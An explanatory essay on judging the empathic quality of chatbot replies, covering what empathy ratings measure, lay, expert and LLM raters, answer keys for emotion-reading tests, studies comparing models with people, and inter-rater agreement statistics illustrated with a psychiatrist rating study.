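# Judging the Empathic Quality of AI When Models May Read Emotions Better Than Their Raters

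## What is judged, who judges it, and why the raters may fall short

People talk about grief, breakups and trouble at work with chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text from patterns learned from large amounts of human writing. Developers and researchers mostly judge the replies by asking other people to score them for empathy. The scores are meant to measure empathic communication, which is the use of words that acknowledge and respond to another person's feelings so that the person feels understood. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) use much the same definition in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, and they deliberately leave aside whether a model can have empathy as a trait.

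In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that he has failed his nursing licence exam for the second time. He adds that his sister had already booked a restaurant to celebrate, and that he has told the family the results are late. One possible reply is pointed: "Saying the results are late sounds lonely. I wonder if the exam is the smaller part of this, and the bigger part is feeling ashamed in front of your sister." Another is warm: "I'm so sorry. You worked so hard for this, and it makes complete sense that you're hurting. One exam doesn't define you, and I'm here whenever you want to talk."

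A paid online worker then reads both replies and scores each for empathy from 1 to 5. She has taken the restaurant and the late results as background detail, so she thinks the man's trouble was an exam. The pointed reply strikes her as odd because it tells him he feels shame, which he never mentioned, and doesn't even say sorry. She gives it a 2 and the warm reply a 5. She hasn't exactly been careless, since everything she noticed supports those scores, but someone who had caught the lie about the results might well have reversed them.

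But the 2 could also be fair. Perhaps the sister is ill and the man doesn't want to worry her, in which case the model has wrongly attributed shame to him. We can't tell from the score alone whether the rater missed real shame or the model was wrong.

### Perceiving, expressing and helping

People use the word "empathy" for each of the several things that have to go right between the man's message and what he does next.

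Emotion perception means working out what someone feels from what they say, write or show. Applied to a model, the term does not imply inner experience. Some emotions are apparent in a message and others are hidden, and Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, set separate test questions for each. One of their conversation scenarios is structured like the exam case. A woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. She does not finish the comparison. One model finished it for her, replying that he could remember a colleague's occasion and still forget her most important day.

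*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity to identify a feeling from the capacity to respond to it, and notes that a person may recognise distress and still produce no supportive response. Conversely, a warm reply can require very little perception when it is so general that changing one noun would make it suit someone who had failed a driving test.

Helping is a separate quality, and it means that something gets better for the man, such as sleeping that night, telling his sister, or booking the resit. The pointed reply might be correct and well phrased but not help him, because he feels caught out and closes the chat, while the warm reply might get him through the evening even if it misses the shame altogether.

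Psychologists distinguished these long before chatbots. In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981) described a sequence in which a listener resonates inwardly with a speaker, then tries to convey that understanding, and the speaker then becomes aware of being understood. In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) explained where this sequence can fail. A therapist may understand an anxious client but hesitate to interrupt, or the session may end first. The therapist may also express that understanding, but the client takes it differently. He therefore expected measures taken at different phases to agree only loosely, and thought a very close fit would be grounds for suspicion.

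Barrett-Lennard's scheme only partly transfers to machines. Its first phase is something the listener feels, and he explicitly excluded a listener who mirrors a speaker's words in a concerned manner with no inner response. By that rule, perhaps nothing a chatbot writes would count. An evaluator can leave that dispute open and still ask whether a reply reflects a correct reading of the man's feelings, whatever process produced it. The sequence also does not include helping the speaker. Barrett-Lennard expected the sense of being understood to be more directly linked to later outcomes than the earlier phases are, but feeling understood is still distinct from those outcomes.

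Which of these an empathy rating measures depends on the question raters are asked, and that question is often vague. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of studies comparing the two, lists eleven that used a single scale, typically running from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". Raters using such a scale have to decide for themselves what the word covers, so each may apply a different definition. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis asks whether people who credit AI with empathy mean that its messages show understanding or that they show compassion. He and his coauthors warn against the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators narrow a broad idea into an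 explicit definition before they build any instrument to measure it.

Better questions exist. Kumar and colleagues set out the wording of four rating schemes, and they ask for noticeably different things.

| Scheme | What the rater decides | What this comes closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings | Perceiving, so far as the wording displays it |
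| EPITOME | Whether the reply conveys warmth, communicates understanding and explores the person's experience | Expressing |
| Perceived Empathy | How far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, cared for and so on | A forecast of how the person will take it |
| Lend an Ear | How far the supporter validated feelings, invited more and paraphrased, or else gave unasked-for advice, turned to themselves or dismissed feelings | Expressing, as visible behaviour |

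None of these schemes lets the rater find out what the person felt. A reply can "communicate an understanding" that is mistaken, and a rater who has only the text may not know. None of them measures whether the person was better off afterwards, either.

Splitting the rating helps somewhat. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) had people score cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy (roughly, understanding a feeling, sharing it and caring about the person) separately from overall quality. Separate scores would show where the exam rater's 2 came from. The pointed reply would still score low, though, because she would mark it down for understanding as well.

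*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) describes a 1960s scale on which trained raters decided whether a therapist's response took away from what the client had said, was interchangeable with it, or added to it. On this scale, the warm reply is interchangeable at best, while the pointed reply adds something if it is right. This fits the therapist Carl Rogers's account of empathy, which included "sensing meanings of which he or she [the client] is scarcely aware". But raters can credit a response for adding a meaning only if they can tell that the meaning was there.

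### Who can judge, and what each judge can see

The obvious person to ask is the recipient, the man who shared the problem and received the support. He has information nobody else has about what he felt as he typed and whether the reply made him feel understood. His own report is therefore the natural criterion, or standard for checking other people's ratings, but it is imperfect. If Rogers was right that people are scarcely aware of some of their own meanings, the man may sincerely deny a shame that he will recognise a week later. He may also score a reply highly because it took his side. Endorsement, which is agreeing with someone's account of what happened or who is to blame, differs from accepting their feelings, but someone who is upset may not feel the difference. He also usually sees only one reply, so he cannot compare it with alternatives.

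A lay rater is someone without professional training in support or counselling who rates other people's conversations, often online and for pay. Lay raters are cheap and plentiful, and they can report how a message strikes an ordinary reader. But they have to guess a stranger's feelings from a few lines of text. Kumar and colleagues note that most people write moderately empathic messages when asked to comfort someone, and worry that people who are unable or unwilling to write a highly empathic message may also fail to appreciate one.

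The inference is plausible but not certain. Many people who can't sing can tell good singing from bad, and someone who could write a better message but is unwilling to may still recognise one. A later paper, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), treats feeling empathy and communicating it as distinct, so a rater might notice a great deal and still write badly. The worry is most serious when recognising a good reply requires noticing the same things as writing one, as it does with the pointed reply.

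Expert raters, such as psychiatrists, counsellors or communication researchers, are trained in what to look for. A counsellor is more likely to pause at the sentence about the late results and ask why the man included it. But the counsellor is reading the same few lines and cannot ask him either. Training can also lead experts to overlook things. Elliott and colleagues describe a client, Mark, an anxious would-be actor who kept suggesting that his early relationship with his parents had something to do with his troubles. His therapist, whose approach did not dwell on the past, at first missed what this meant to him and so closed off the subject. Two experts with different clinical outlooks may score the same reply differently for principled reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) discusses this possibility.

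An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare responses. It can apply long guidelines to more replies than a human panel could, and it might well catch the lie that the paid worker skimmed past. But it has no more access to the man than the human outsiders do, and it may be too similar to the model it is judging. If both learned from much the same text, both may read shame into a message that contains none, and the judge's approval would wrongly seem to confirm the model's reading.

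The fifth option, after these four kinds of judge, is an outcome measure, which records the recipient's later symptoms, loneliness or behaviour. It is the only one of the five that bears directly on whether the reply helped, but outcomes take time to appear and are hard to attribute to a single reply. If the man tells his sister the truth on Friday, he may have done so because of the reply or because the restaurant rang to confirm the booking. An improvement also doesn't show that the model perceived anything, since the warm reply might have produced it too.

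### Agreement and being right

Evaluators often defend their ratings by showing that the raters agreed. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently raters give the same scores to the same responses. But highly reliable scores can still have little validity, which is how well they measure the quality they are meant to measure.

Suppose five friends have dinner with a woman who laughs at every joke. Afterwards, each of them rates her mood eight out of ten. She had received a frightening diagnosis that afternoon and decided to keep it to herself for the evening. The friends agree perfectly, but they all make the same mistake because they saw only her cheerful behavior and didn't know about the diagnosis.

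*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of LLMs as judges, links reliability to random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, and validity to systematic error. Adding raters reduces only random error. Suppose the pointed reply deserves a 4.5 from anyone who knows the whole story, but every rater misses the lie, so they all score it 2 points too low. Each rater also has private quirks that push the score up or down by about half a point. The typical error these quirks leave in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, to about 0.16 points with ten raters and 0.05 with a hundred. The 2-point error does not shrink, so the mean settles near 2.5 however many raters are added.

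The figure of 4.5 is a convenience. Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check a measurement against, and how empathic a response was is a very abstract question. The narrower questions are easier to check. Ratings of perceiving can be checked against the recipient's own report, and ratings of helping against outcomes. Expression is harder to check, because a phrase's warmth depends largely on whether readers find it warm.

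For that reason, calling the exam rater's scores invalid is too simple. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, not of the test itself. Her 2 and her 5 may be excellent evidence of how the replies will strike other hurried strangers, but they are poor evidence of which reply showed a better understanding of the man.

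### When the rater may perceive less than the model

Developers use ratings to compare models, choose which version to release and support claims about how AI replies compare with human ones. They also use ratings in preference-based training, which adjusts a model to produce the responses that raters or users prefer.

Both uses are easiest to defend when the rater sees at least as much in a message as the model does. That is no longer a safe assumption. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) and *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) both report that models match or beat people at reading emotion on some tests. It is therefore unclear what a human rating shows when the rater may perceive less than the model.

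If the system is clumsy and the rater attentive, a score of 2 most likely means the reply was bad. If the system is perceptive, a 2 might mean that the model noticed shame the rater missed, that it imagined the shame, or that it was right but should have waited before mentioning it. High scores are also harder to interpret, because raters might give the warm reply a 5 either because they judged that nothing important was missing or because they failed to notice that something was. Recruiting more raters of the same kind will not distinguish these cases. Asking the man privately what he was feeling, before he reads either reply, would at least help show whether the model detected shame or imagined it.

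## Testing whether a model reads emotions better than its raters

Asking the man what he felt would settle one case. To find out whether a model generally reads feelings better than its raters, an evaluator has to ask the writers of a few hundred messages what they felt, and have both the model and the raters guess. Psychologists have given people tests like this for decades, and most of the method also applies to models.

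The evaluator first collects items, which may be messages, voice clips or photographs, each with a question about what the person feels. The model and the raters answer the same questions from the same material. The raters should be the people who will later score the replies, or at least people recruited in the same way, since we can learn little about a panel of counsellors by testing undergraduates. The evaluator then scores both sets of answers against an answer key that came from neither the model nor the raters.

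When questions offer a choice of emotions, the score is the percentage answered correctly. When they ask how sad someone is from 0 to 10, researchers often use a correlation, which measures how closely the guesses rise and fall with the true values. Correlations ignore constant errors, so a model that overestimates everyone's sadness by three points can still correlate perfectly with the true values. The average size of the error is therefore worth reporting as well.

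An overall accuracy score can hide a weakness on one emotion. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test on photographs of posed faces in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the emotion correctly 86% of the time. Fear was the exception, and the models tested mistook it for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. For a service that works with frightened people, that weakness matters more than the overall score. However, reporting results by emotion requires more test items. With only 20 fear items, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points, which is enough to obscure most differences between a model and a person.

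Choosing the answer key is harder than these steps. An evaluator can take the correct answers from the majority, from experts, or from the person who had the feeling, and that choice can determine whether the model or its raters score higher.

### The majority's answer

The easiest answer key to make is whatever most people say. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) explains the two usual versions with a photograph of a face. Suppose 60% of people call the face sad, 20% scared, 15% angry and 5% happy. Under mode scoring, "sad" earns 1 point and every other answer earns 0. Under proportion scoring, each answer earns the share of people who chose it, so "sad" earns 0.60 and "scared" earns 0.20.

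In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues made a serious argument for scoring their own tests of emotional intelligence by consensus. The tests treat reasoning about emotions as an ability with right and wrong answers. They argued that emotional expression evolved as a shared signal, and that people have probably come to agree on what many emotions mean. Knowledge about emotions is largely knowledge about how people in general react, unlike physics, where a whole class can be wrong about how fast heavy objects fall. *Consensus Based Measurement* (2005) gives the more practical justification that some fields have no certified experts and no settled body of facts to consult.

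Scoring a model against the majority answer can underrate it when it reads emotions better than the raters do. Suppose a test has 100 items with two possible answers each. The raters' majority answer is right on 70 items and the model's answer is right on 90, and the model's errors are independent of the majority's. Both are right on 63 items (0.7 × 0.9 × 100) and both are wrong on 3 (0.3 × 0.1 × 100). Because each item has only two options, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so the model matches the majority on 66 items. An evaluator who used the majority answers as the key would report that the model scored 66%. Someone who noticed nothing in the messages but could always predict the majority answer would score 100%.

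The model and the majority differ on the other 34 items. The model is right on 27 of these and the majority on 7, but the model is marked wrong on all 34. A model that never made a mistake would score only 70%.

Errors probably aren't independent in practice, since a message that misleads people may also mislead a model trained on people's writing. If all ten of the model's errors fell on items that the majority also got wrong, the match would rise by 14 points to 80%, even though the model would be reading emotions no better than before.

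Psychologists debated this about human test-takers long before the question arose for models. In 2001 Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews suggested that a test scored by consensus might measure conformity, citing a writer or artist who finds an original way to express an emotion. Mayer and colleagues replied that agreeing on the right answer is not the same as thinking conventionally. Readers also score well on comprehension tests by taking the same point from a text as everyone else, and playing off key rarely makes a composer creative.

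That is a good answer about artists, but it doesn't help the exceptional perceiver. Someone who spots the shame in the exam message has applied an ordinary emotional rule (people hide what they are ashamed of) to a detail the others skipped, rather than inventing a new rule. She still loses the point under a majority key.

Proportion scoring reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. Under both proportion and mode scoring, the most common answer always earns the most, so nobody can outscore a person who gives it every time. Barchard and Russell preferred proportion scoring because mode scoring disadvantages any small group whose most common answer differs from the larger group's, and they pointed out that experts are such a group. MacCann, Roberts and colleagues, in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, had already compared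 five versions of consensus scoring, including these two.

The same problem affects how we read some results about models. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) generated 1,280 questions about short stories, collected about 20 human answers to each, and treated the majority's choice as correct. On one set of questions, which asked what had happened given how the character felt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority 89% of the time, while individual participants matched the majority of the others 76% of the time. The model was therefore better than a typical participant at giving the majority's answer, which is a useful skill but can't show that it saw anything the majority missed.

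### The experts' answer

The obvious solution is to have experts set the answer key, but early results were discouraging. For their first large test, Mayer and his coauthors used two of themselves as the experts. When Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews scored the test with both the expert key and the majority key, the two resulting measures of general ability correlated only 0.26. They concluded that one of the two scoring methods should probably be dropped.

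Mayer and colleagues responded with a newer test, using 21 members of a professional society of emotion researchers as the experts. When they scored more than 2,000 test-takers with both keys, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. They took this as support for both keys, reasoning that experts gain their expertise on emotion partly by studying how people in general react. The critics replied in *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, acknowledging that the methods now agreed more closely but still calling the scoring problematic.

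The 0.98 correlation is a problem for testing a model against its raters, because an expert key that ranks people almost exactly as the majority key does can't give an unusually good perceiver much more credit. Experts can disagree with the majority. Mayer and his coauthors give the example of a bully. Most people would say he hits others because he is unhappy with himself, while some research suggests bullies tend to have high self-esteem. But the test doesn't seem to have had many items like that.

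Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, analyzed the same test item by item, using answers from 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. The items were generally too easy to separate strong test-takers from very strong ones. On 43 of the 50 items about faces and pictures, the most common answer was that the emotion was absent. People therefore mostly scored well on these items by reporting no emotion, and someone who detected a faint trace of sadness would have lost marks.

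They also found that on several items the experts' preferred answer was not the one associated with the highest estimated ability. This is weak evidence that the key marks gifted people wrong, because the ability estimates came from the same test, scored with the same experts' answers. The finding mainly shows that the key is internally inconsistent.

The test's scoring has since changed. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues recalled the objection that a general consensus might miss people who are particularly adept at understanding emotions. For the new edition, they gave eight research psychologists manuals summarising the relevant studies, had them discuss the items and agree on the answers as a group, and removed any item on which they couldn't agree. This method, which they call veridical scoring, ties each answer to research instead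 of majority opinion, which is a real improvement. But the items experts disagree on are likely to include those where a very good perceiver would stand out. If two of the eight saw shame in the exam message and the others didn't, the message would be removed from the test.

A test author can also build expert knowledge into the items by choosing a theory of emotion and writing each scenario to fit it. Mayer and colleagues object that not everyone will accept any one theory, and that theories fit the facts imperfectly. Gandhi and colleagues labeled their stories according to theory before collecting any human answers. On one set of questions with four emotions to choose from, people matched the majority of the other participants 69% of the time, while the theory's label matched the majority only 41% of the time. The researchers therefore stopped using the theoretical labels as an answer key.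 No one can say whether the theory or the majority was wrong, because the characters were fictional and had no real feelings to check the answers against.

The best-known result in the field comes from Schlegel and colleagues, who gave six models five published tests of emotional intelligence in December 2024 and January 2025, running each test ten times per model. The models averaged 81% correct, while people had averaged 56%. The answer key came from experts for one test and from theory for the other four, in one case with the help of data on which cues go with which emotion. None of the keys came from a majority vote, so the models can't have outscored people by giving the most popular answers.

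The 25-point gap comes from five tests, but only two of them ask what a person feels or why. The other three ask what someone should do or think about a feeling. On the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, which uses scenarios of two or three sentences, the models averaged 78% and people 60%. On the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, which uses longer stories with two emotions blended or in sequence, the models averaged 85% and people 67%. The models' lead in emotion perception is therefore about 18 points on each test, which is smaller than the 25-point gap but still large.

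The human scores came from the original validation studies, whose participants were mostly students, university staff and paid online workers. An evaluator's own raters might do better or worse. The models may also have already seen some of the questions, since the full item lists for three of the tests are online. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the other two tests are under copyright and the models still averaged 86% and 75% on them. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which were about as hard as the originals when 467 people took both. Readers judged only 12% of its scenarios to be close to an existing one.

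A bigger limitation is that these items measure knowledge of what people typically feel. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, by the same researchers, includes an item in which Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels fear. The correct cause is footsteps in a dark alley, and one of the wrong ones is a barking dog behind a fence. Footsteps are the right answer for most people, but not for someone whom a dog bit last year. Reading the exam message requires both this general knowledge and working out what this particular man feels, which only he can confirm.

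### The person's own answer

Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's estimate of a person's feelings matches that person's own report. This measure comes closest to what a rater of emotional support has to do, because it involves a real person's feelings and the correct answers don't depend on what other observers think.

Oded and colleagues compared how well models and students read emotions, using videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. They gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini only the transcripts. Some of the 127 students read the same transcripts, while others watched the videos and so also had the speakers' faces, gestures and tone of voice. The models equalled or beat the students, both overall and on positive and negative emotions separately.

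The students who watched had more information than the models, so a lack of information can't explain why they did no better. Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not make full use of the information in the words. The students might have done better with more effort or better pay, but that hardly matters for an evaluator, because paid raters who judge dozens of conversations in an afternoon won't make full use of the words either.

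The main evidence on the other side comes from *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built EXPRESS, a collection of more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They blanked out the emotion word and asked 14 models to fill it in. GPT-4o gave the writer's exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when it first saw four similar examples.

Exact matching is harsh because it counts "thankful" as wrong when the writer put "grateful". The researchers therefore also broke each word down into eight basic emotions plus positive and negative sentiment, and checked whether the whole profile matched. GPT-4o's best score on this measure was 44%. Some of the errors would matter in a support conversation. Models often understated the feeling, writing "angry" where the writer had said "furious", or "afraid" for "terrified".

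These numbers are much lower than Schlegel's 81%, but there are 251 possible words here instead of four or five options. More importantly, the study has no score for human readers filling in the same blanks. It shows that models often miss the writer's word, but not whether the raters would miss it more often.

The task may also partly measure how well a model predicts the word people tend to type in a given sentence. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 built to fill in blanks, found the exact word 32% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did without examples. RoBERTa is unlikely to understand people's troubles as well as GPT-4o does, so a good part of the score probably comes from this kind of word prediction.

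Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's answer and the writer's belonged to different basic emotions. Three emotion experts read each post and chose the better word without knowing which was the model's. The majority chose the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and judged the two equally good for 5. On the other 22, all three experts chose differently. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.21), and two of them leaned towards the model while the third leaned towards the writer.

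A split of 97 to 89 is about what coin tosses would produce, so it doesn't show that the model did better than the writers. But the model's score depends heavily on the answer key. GPT-4o was wrong on all 213 posts when judged by the writers' own reports. With the experts' votes as the key, it would have been right on nearly half of them, and the writers would have been wrong about their own feelings almost as often. The experts tended to choose the model's word because it was more specific or better fitted the definition of an emotion, and the writer's because it fitted the rest of the post. An expert key may therefore favour a model that has learned textbook definitions of emotions.

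Psychologists have also had doubts about relying on the person's own report. Mayer and colleagues list this method, called "target scoring", among those that test designers discarded, because it suits only some questions and because some people respond in idiosyncratic ways. The second reason matters for a test of general knowledge about emotions, but not for a chatbot talking to that very person, because the idiosyncratic answer is then the right one. Barchard and Russell raise the more serious doubt that people's introspection may be inaccurate.

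When people's reports of their own feelings serve as the answer key, misnaming a feeling affects scores differently from concealing it. Suppose people pick the wrong word for their own feelings on 5% of two-option items, more or less at random. A reader who is truly right 90% of the time would then score 86%, and one who is right 70% of the time would score 68%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, but the better reader still scores higher, so random mistakes in the key are tolerable.

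Concealment is worse because its errors are systematic. If the man hides his shame from both the chatbot and the researcher, his report will match the answers of the raters who took his message at face value, not that of the model that detected the shame. Scoring against his report then favours the less perceptive reader, as scoring against the majority key did, on exactly the messages where perceptiveness matters.

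Asking him privately, before he sees any reply, and assuring him that his family will never read his answer both reduce this risk. Rating a list of feelings is better than choosing one word, since he can feel both disappointed and ashamed. Asking again a week later may reveal feelings he wasn't ready to admit or hadn't recognised.

Asking him whether the model's reading was right can lead him to agree just because the suggestion sounds confident. One safeguard is to mix the model's suggestion with plausible feelings that nobody proposed. If he accepts those just as readily, his agreement is weak evidence that the model was right.

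### Voices and faces

Everything so far concerns words, and models do much worse when the feeling is only in the voice. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models that take in sound directly, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A speech synthesiser read the same neutrally worded question in a neutral voice and in a frustrated one. Ten human listeners told the two apart in 65.3% of judgments on 15-second excerpts. The models scored between 48% and 50%, and guessing would give 50%.

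The models called nearly every clip neutral rather than confusing one emotion with another. They can detect stronger emotion, since seven of the eight recognised intense acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, they labelled 40% to 75% of clips frustrated, although the instructions were to judge only the tone.

The researchers could examine the internal processing of two of the models, and they found traces of the frustrated voice that mostly faded before the answer. A test that relies on a model's answer can therefore miss something the model has registered.

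The answer key here is the instruction given to the synthesiser, so nobody was actually frustrated, and the study covers only one mild emotion in English. The human score isn't especially impressive, because listeners also heard frustration in a quarter of the neutral clips. Still, people beat every model, including several recent ones, by 15 to 17 points on the same recordings. If the man had spoken his message instead of typing it, a rater who listened to it might have caught something the model missed.

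*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used two tests in which people judge someone's state of mind from a photograph of the eyes. GPT-4o did better than people when the photographs were upright and worse when they were upside down. Users will rarely send upside-down photographs, but the result suggests that the model gets its answers in a different way from people, so it may fail in conditions that wouldn't trouble a human rater. Its errors were also consistent from one trial to the next, so averaging ten runs wouldn't remove them.

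### What an evaluator can claim

It is safe to say that models read emotions better than the average person in short written scenarios with a fixed choice of answers. The models Schlegel and her colleagues tested are nearly two years old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to do worse.

Models seem to read emotions in true stories, told in people's own words, at least as well as students do. This result bears most directly on ratings of emotional support. A developer who pays lay raters to score text conversations should assume that the model may sometimes read emotions better than the raters do, and should treat a low score for an unexpected reading as a reason to check with the person who wrote the message.

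None of these studies compared a model with counsellors or psychiatrists on the same emotion-reading task. The experts in the EXPRESS comparison chose between two answers, which is easier than supplying one. So the evidence doesn't show that a model reads people better than trained raters do. Nor does it show this for long conversations, in which feelings shift and the model's replies affect them, or for cultures very different from the Western ones in which researchers developed and ran most of these tests.

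Human listeners are better than models at judging emotion in speech when the emotion is mild and the words don't reveal it. An evaluator who gives them only a transcript loses that advantage. GPT-4o can beat people at reading eyes in still photographs, but anyone relying on it to detect fear should test fear separately.

The exam message remains the hardest case, because the man didn't name his shame and might not admit to it. A model's average score on hundreds of openly told stories is a reason to take its reading of him seriously, but it can't show that the reading is correct.

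## Measuring agreement among raters and what it proves

Few evaluators can ask the writer of every message what they were feeling. Most instead report how closely their raters agreed, as a kappa, an intraclass correlation or an alpha. A paper that reports 0.82 may have had raters who did a better job than those in a paper that reports 0.43, but it may also have used a different statistic, averaged scores from a different number of raters, or chosen replies that differed more from one another.

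### Four statistics on one small table

Suppose two raters, Dana and Lewis, score five chatbot replies for empathy from 1 to 5.

| Reply | Dana | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two raters gave the same score to two of the five replies, or 40%. Some of that could be luck. If each rater had shuffled their own scores among the replies at random, they would still have matched 20% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25.

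The kappa of 0.25 understates how closely Dana and Lewis agree. They never differ by more than a point, but plain kappa treats a 5 against a 4 the same as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more, usually by squaring them. It then equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap under random pairing. Dana and Lewis have gaps of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their average squared gap is 0.6. Pairing each of her scores with each of his gives an average squared gap of 3.8. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/3.8, or 0.84.

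To define the intraclass correlation (ICC), Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as the sum of the overall average, how much better or worse the reply is than average, how generous the rater is, and noise. Noise includes passing inattention and a rater's particular reaction to a particular reply. The ICC for a single rater, ICC(2,1), is the variance between replies divided by the sum of the variances for replies, raters and noise. An analysis of variance on the table estimates these three variances at 2.0, 0.15 and 0.15, so ICC(2,1) is 2.0/2.3, or 0.87.

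Averaging the scores of k raters divides the rater and noise variances by k. Using these smaller variances gives ICC(2,k), which for Dana and Lewis is 2.0/(2.0 + 0.075 + 0.075), or 0.93. This is higher than the 0.87 for one person's scores because it describes the average of two people's scores, not because either person rated better.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. When squared gaps measure disagreement, the observed disagreement is again 0.6. The expected disagreement is 4.02, the average squared gap across all pairs of the ten scores, regardless of who gave them, so alpha is 0.85.

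| Statistic | Dana and Lewis | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.84 | Two raters score every reply on an ordered scale |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.87 | The same raters score every reply, and the evaluator wants to know how far to trust one rater like them |
| ICC(2,k) | 0.93 | The same raters score every reply, and the evaluator will use only their average |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | Any number of raters, including online panels where each worker scores only some of the replies |

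When two raters score hundreds of replies, quadratically weighted kappa and ICC(2,1) are almost equal. The gap between ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) remains even with many replies, so a reader comparing papers should check which one each paper reports.

The ICC also has a "consistency" version, which leaves out the variance between raters. It suits an evaluator who only wants to rank replies, because a harsh rater who marks everything down by a point doesn't change the order. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when raters differ in strictness, because the gap between the two values shows how much of the disagreement comes from strictness.

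### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Dana and Lewis agree unusually well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained clinicians agree as well when they judge AI replies to people in distress. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, covering conditions from suicidal thoughts and psychosis to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

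Three certified psychiatrists held a 90-minute calibration session in which they went through the scales, discussed what each score should mean, and practised on spare examples. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply. Their scores agreed poorly on every factor.

| Factor | One psychiatrist, ICC(2,1) | Average of three, ICC(2,3) | Krippendorff's alpha |
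|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

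An ICC of 0.204 means only about a fifth of the variation in empathy scores came from differences between replies. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. Under the convention Jafari and colleagues follow, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Raters agreed most on active listening, which the rubric ties to reflecting and paraphrasing, and a rater can point to a paraphrase in the reply.

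The researchers also measured how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. The distance was largest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.60 of a point), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60) and supporting self-harm (0.57), and smallest for ADHD (0.46). The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 of a point. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 lie an average of 0.44 from their mean, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 lie an average of 0.67 from theirs, so even on the suicide items the psychiatrists were usually a point or two apart. They didn't read the replies in wholly different ways, but a point can matter a great deal when a developer is deciding whether a reply to a suicidal person is acceptable.

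Interviews afterwards explained some of the gaps. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most harmless replies, even if they were of limited help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered safe but cold replies a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances and was the strictest of the three. A's average score for empathy was 1.24 points higher than C's.

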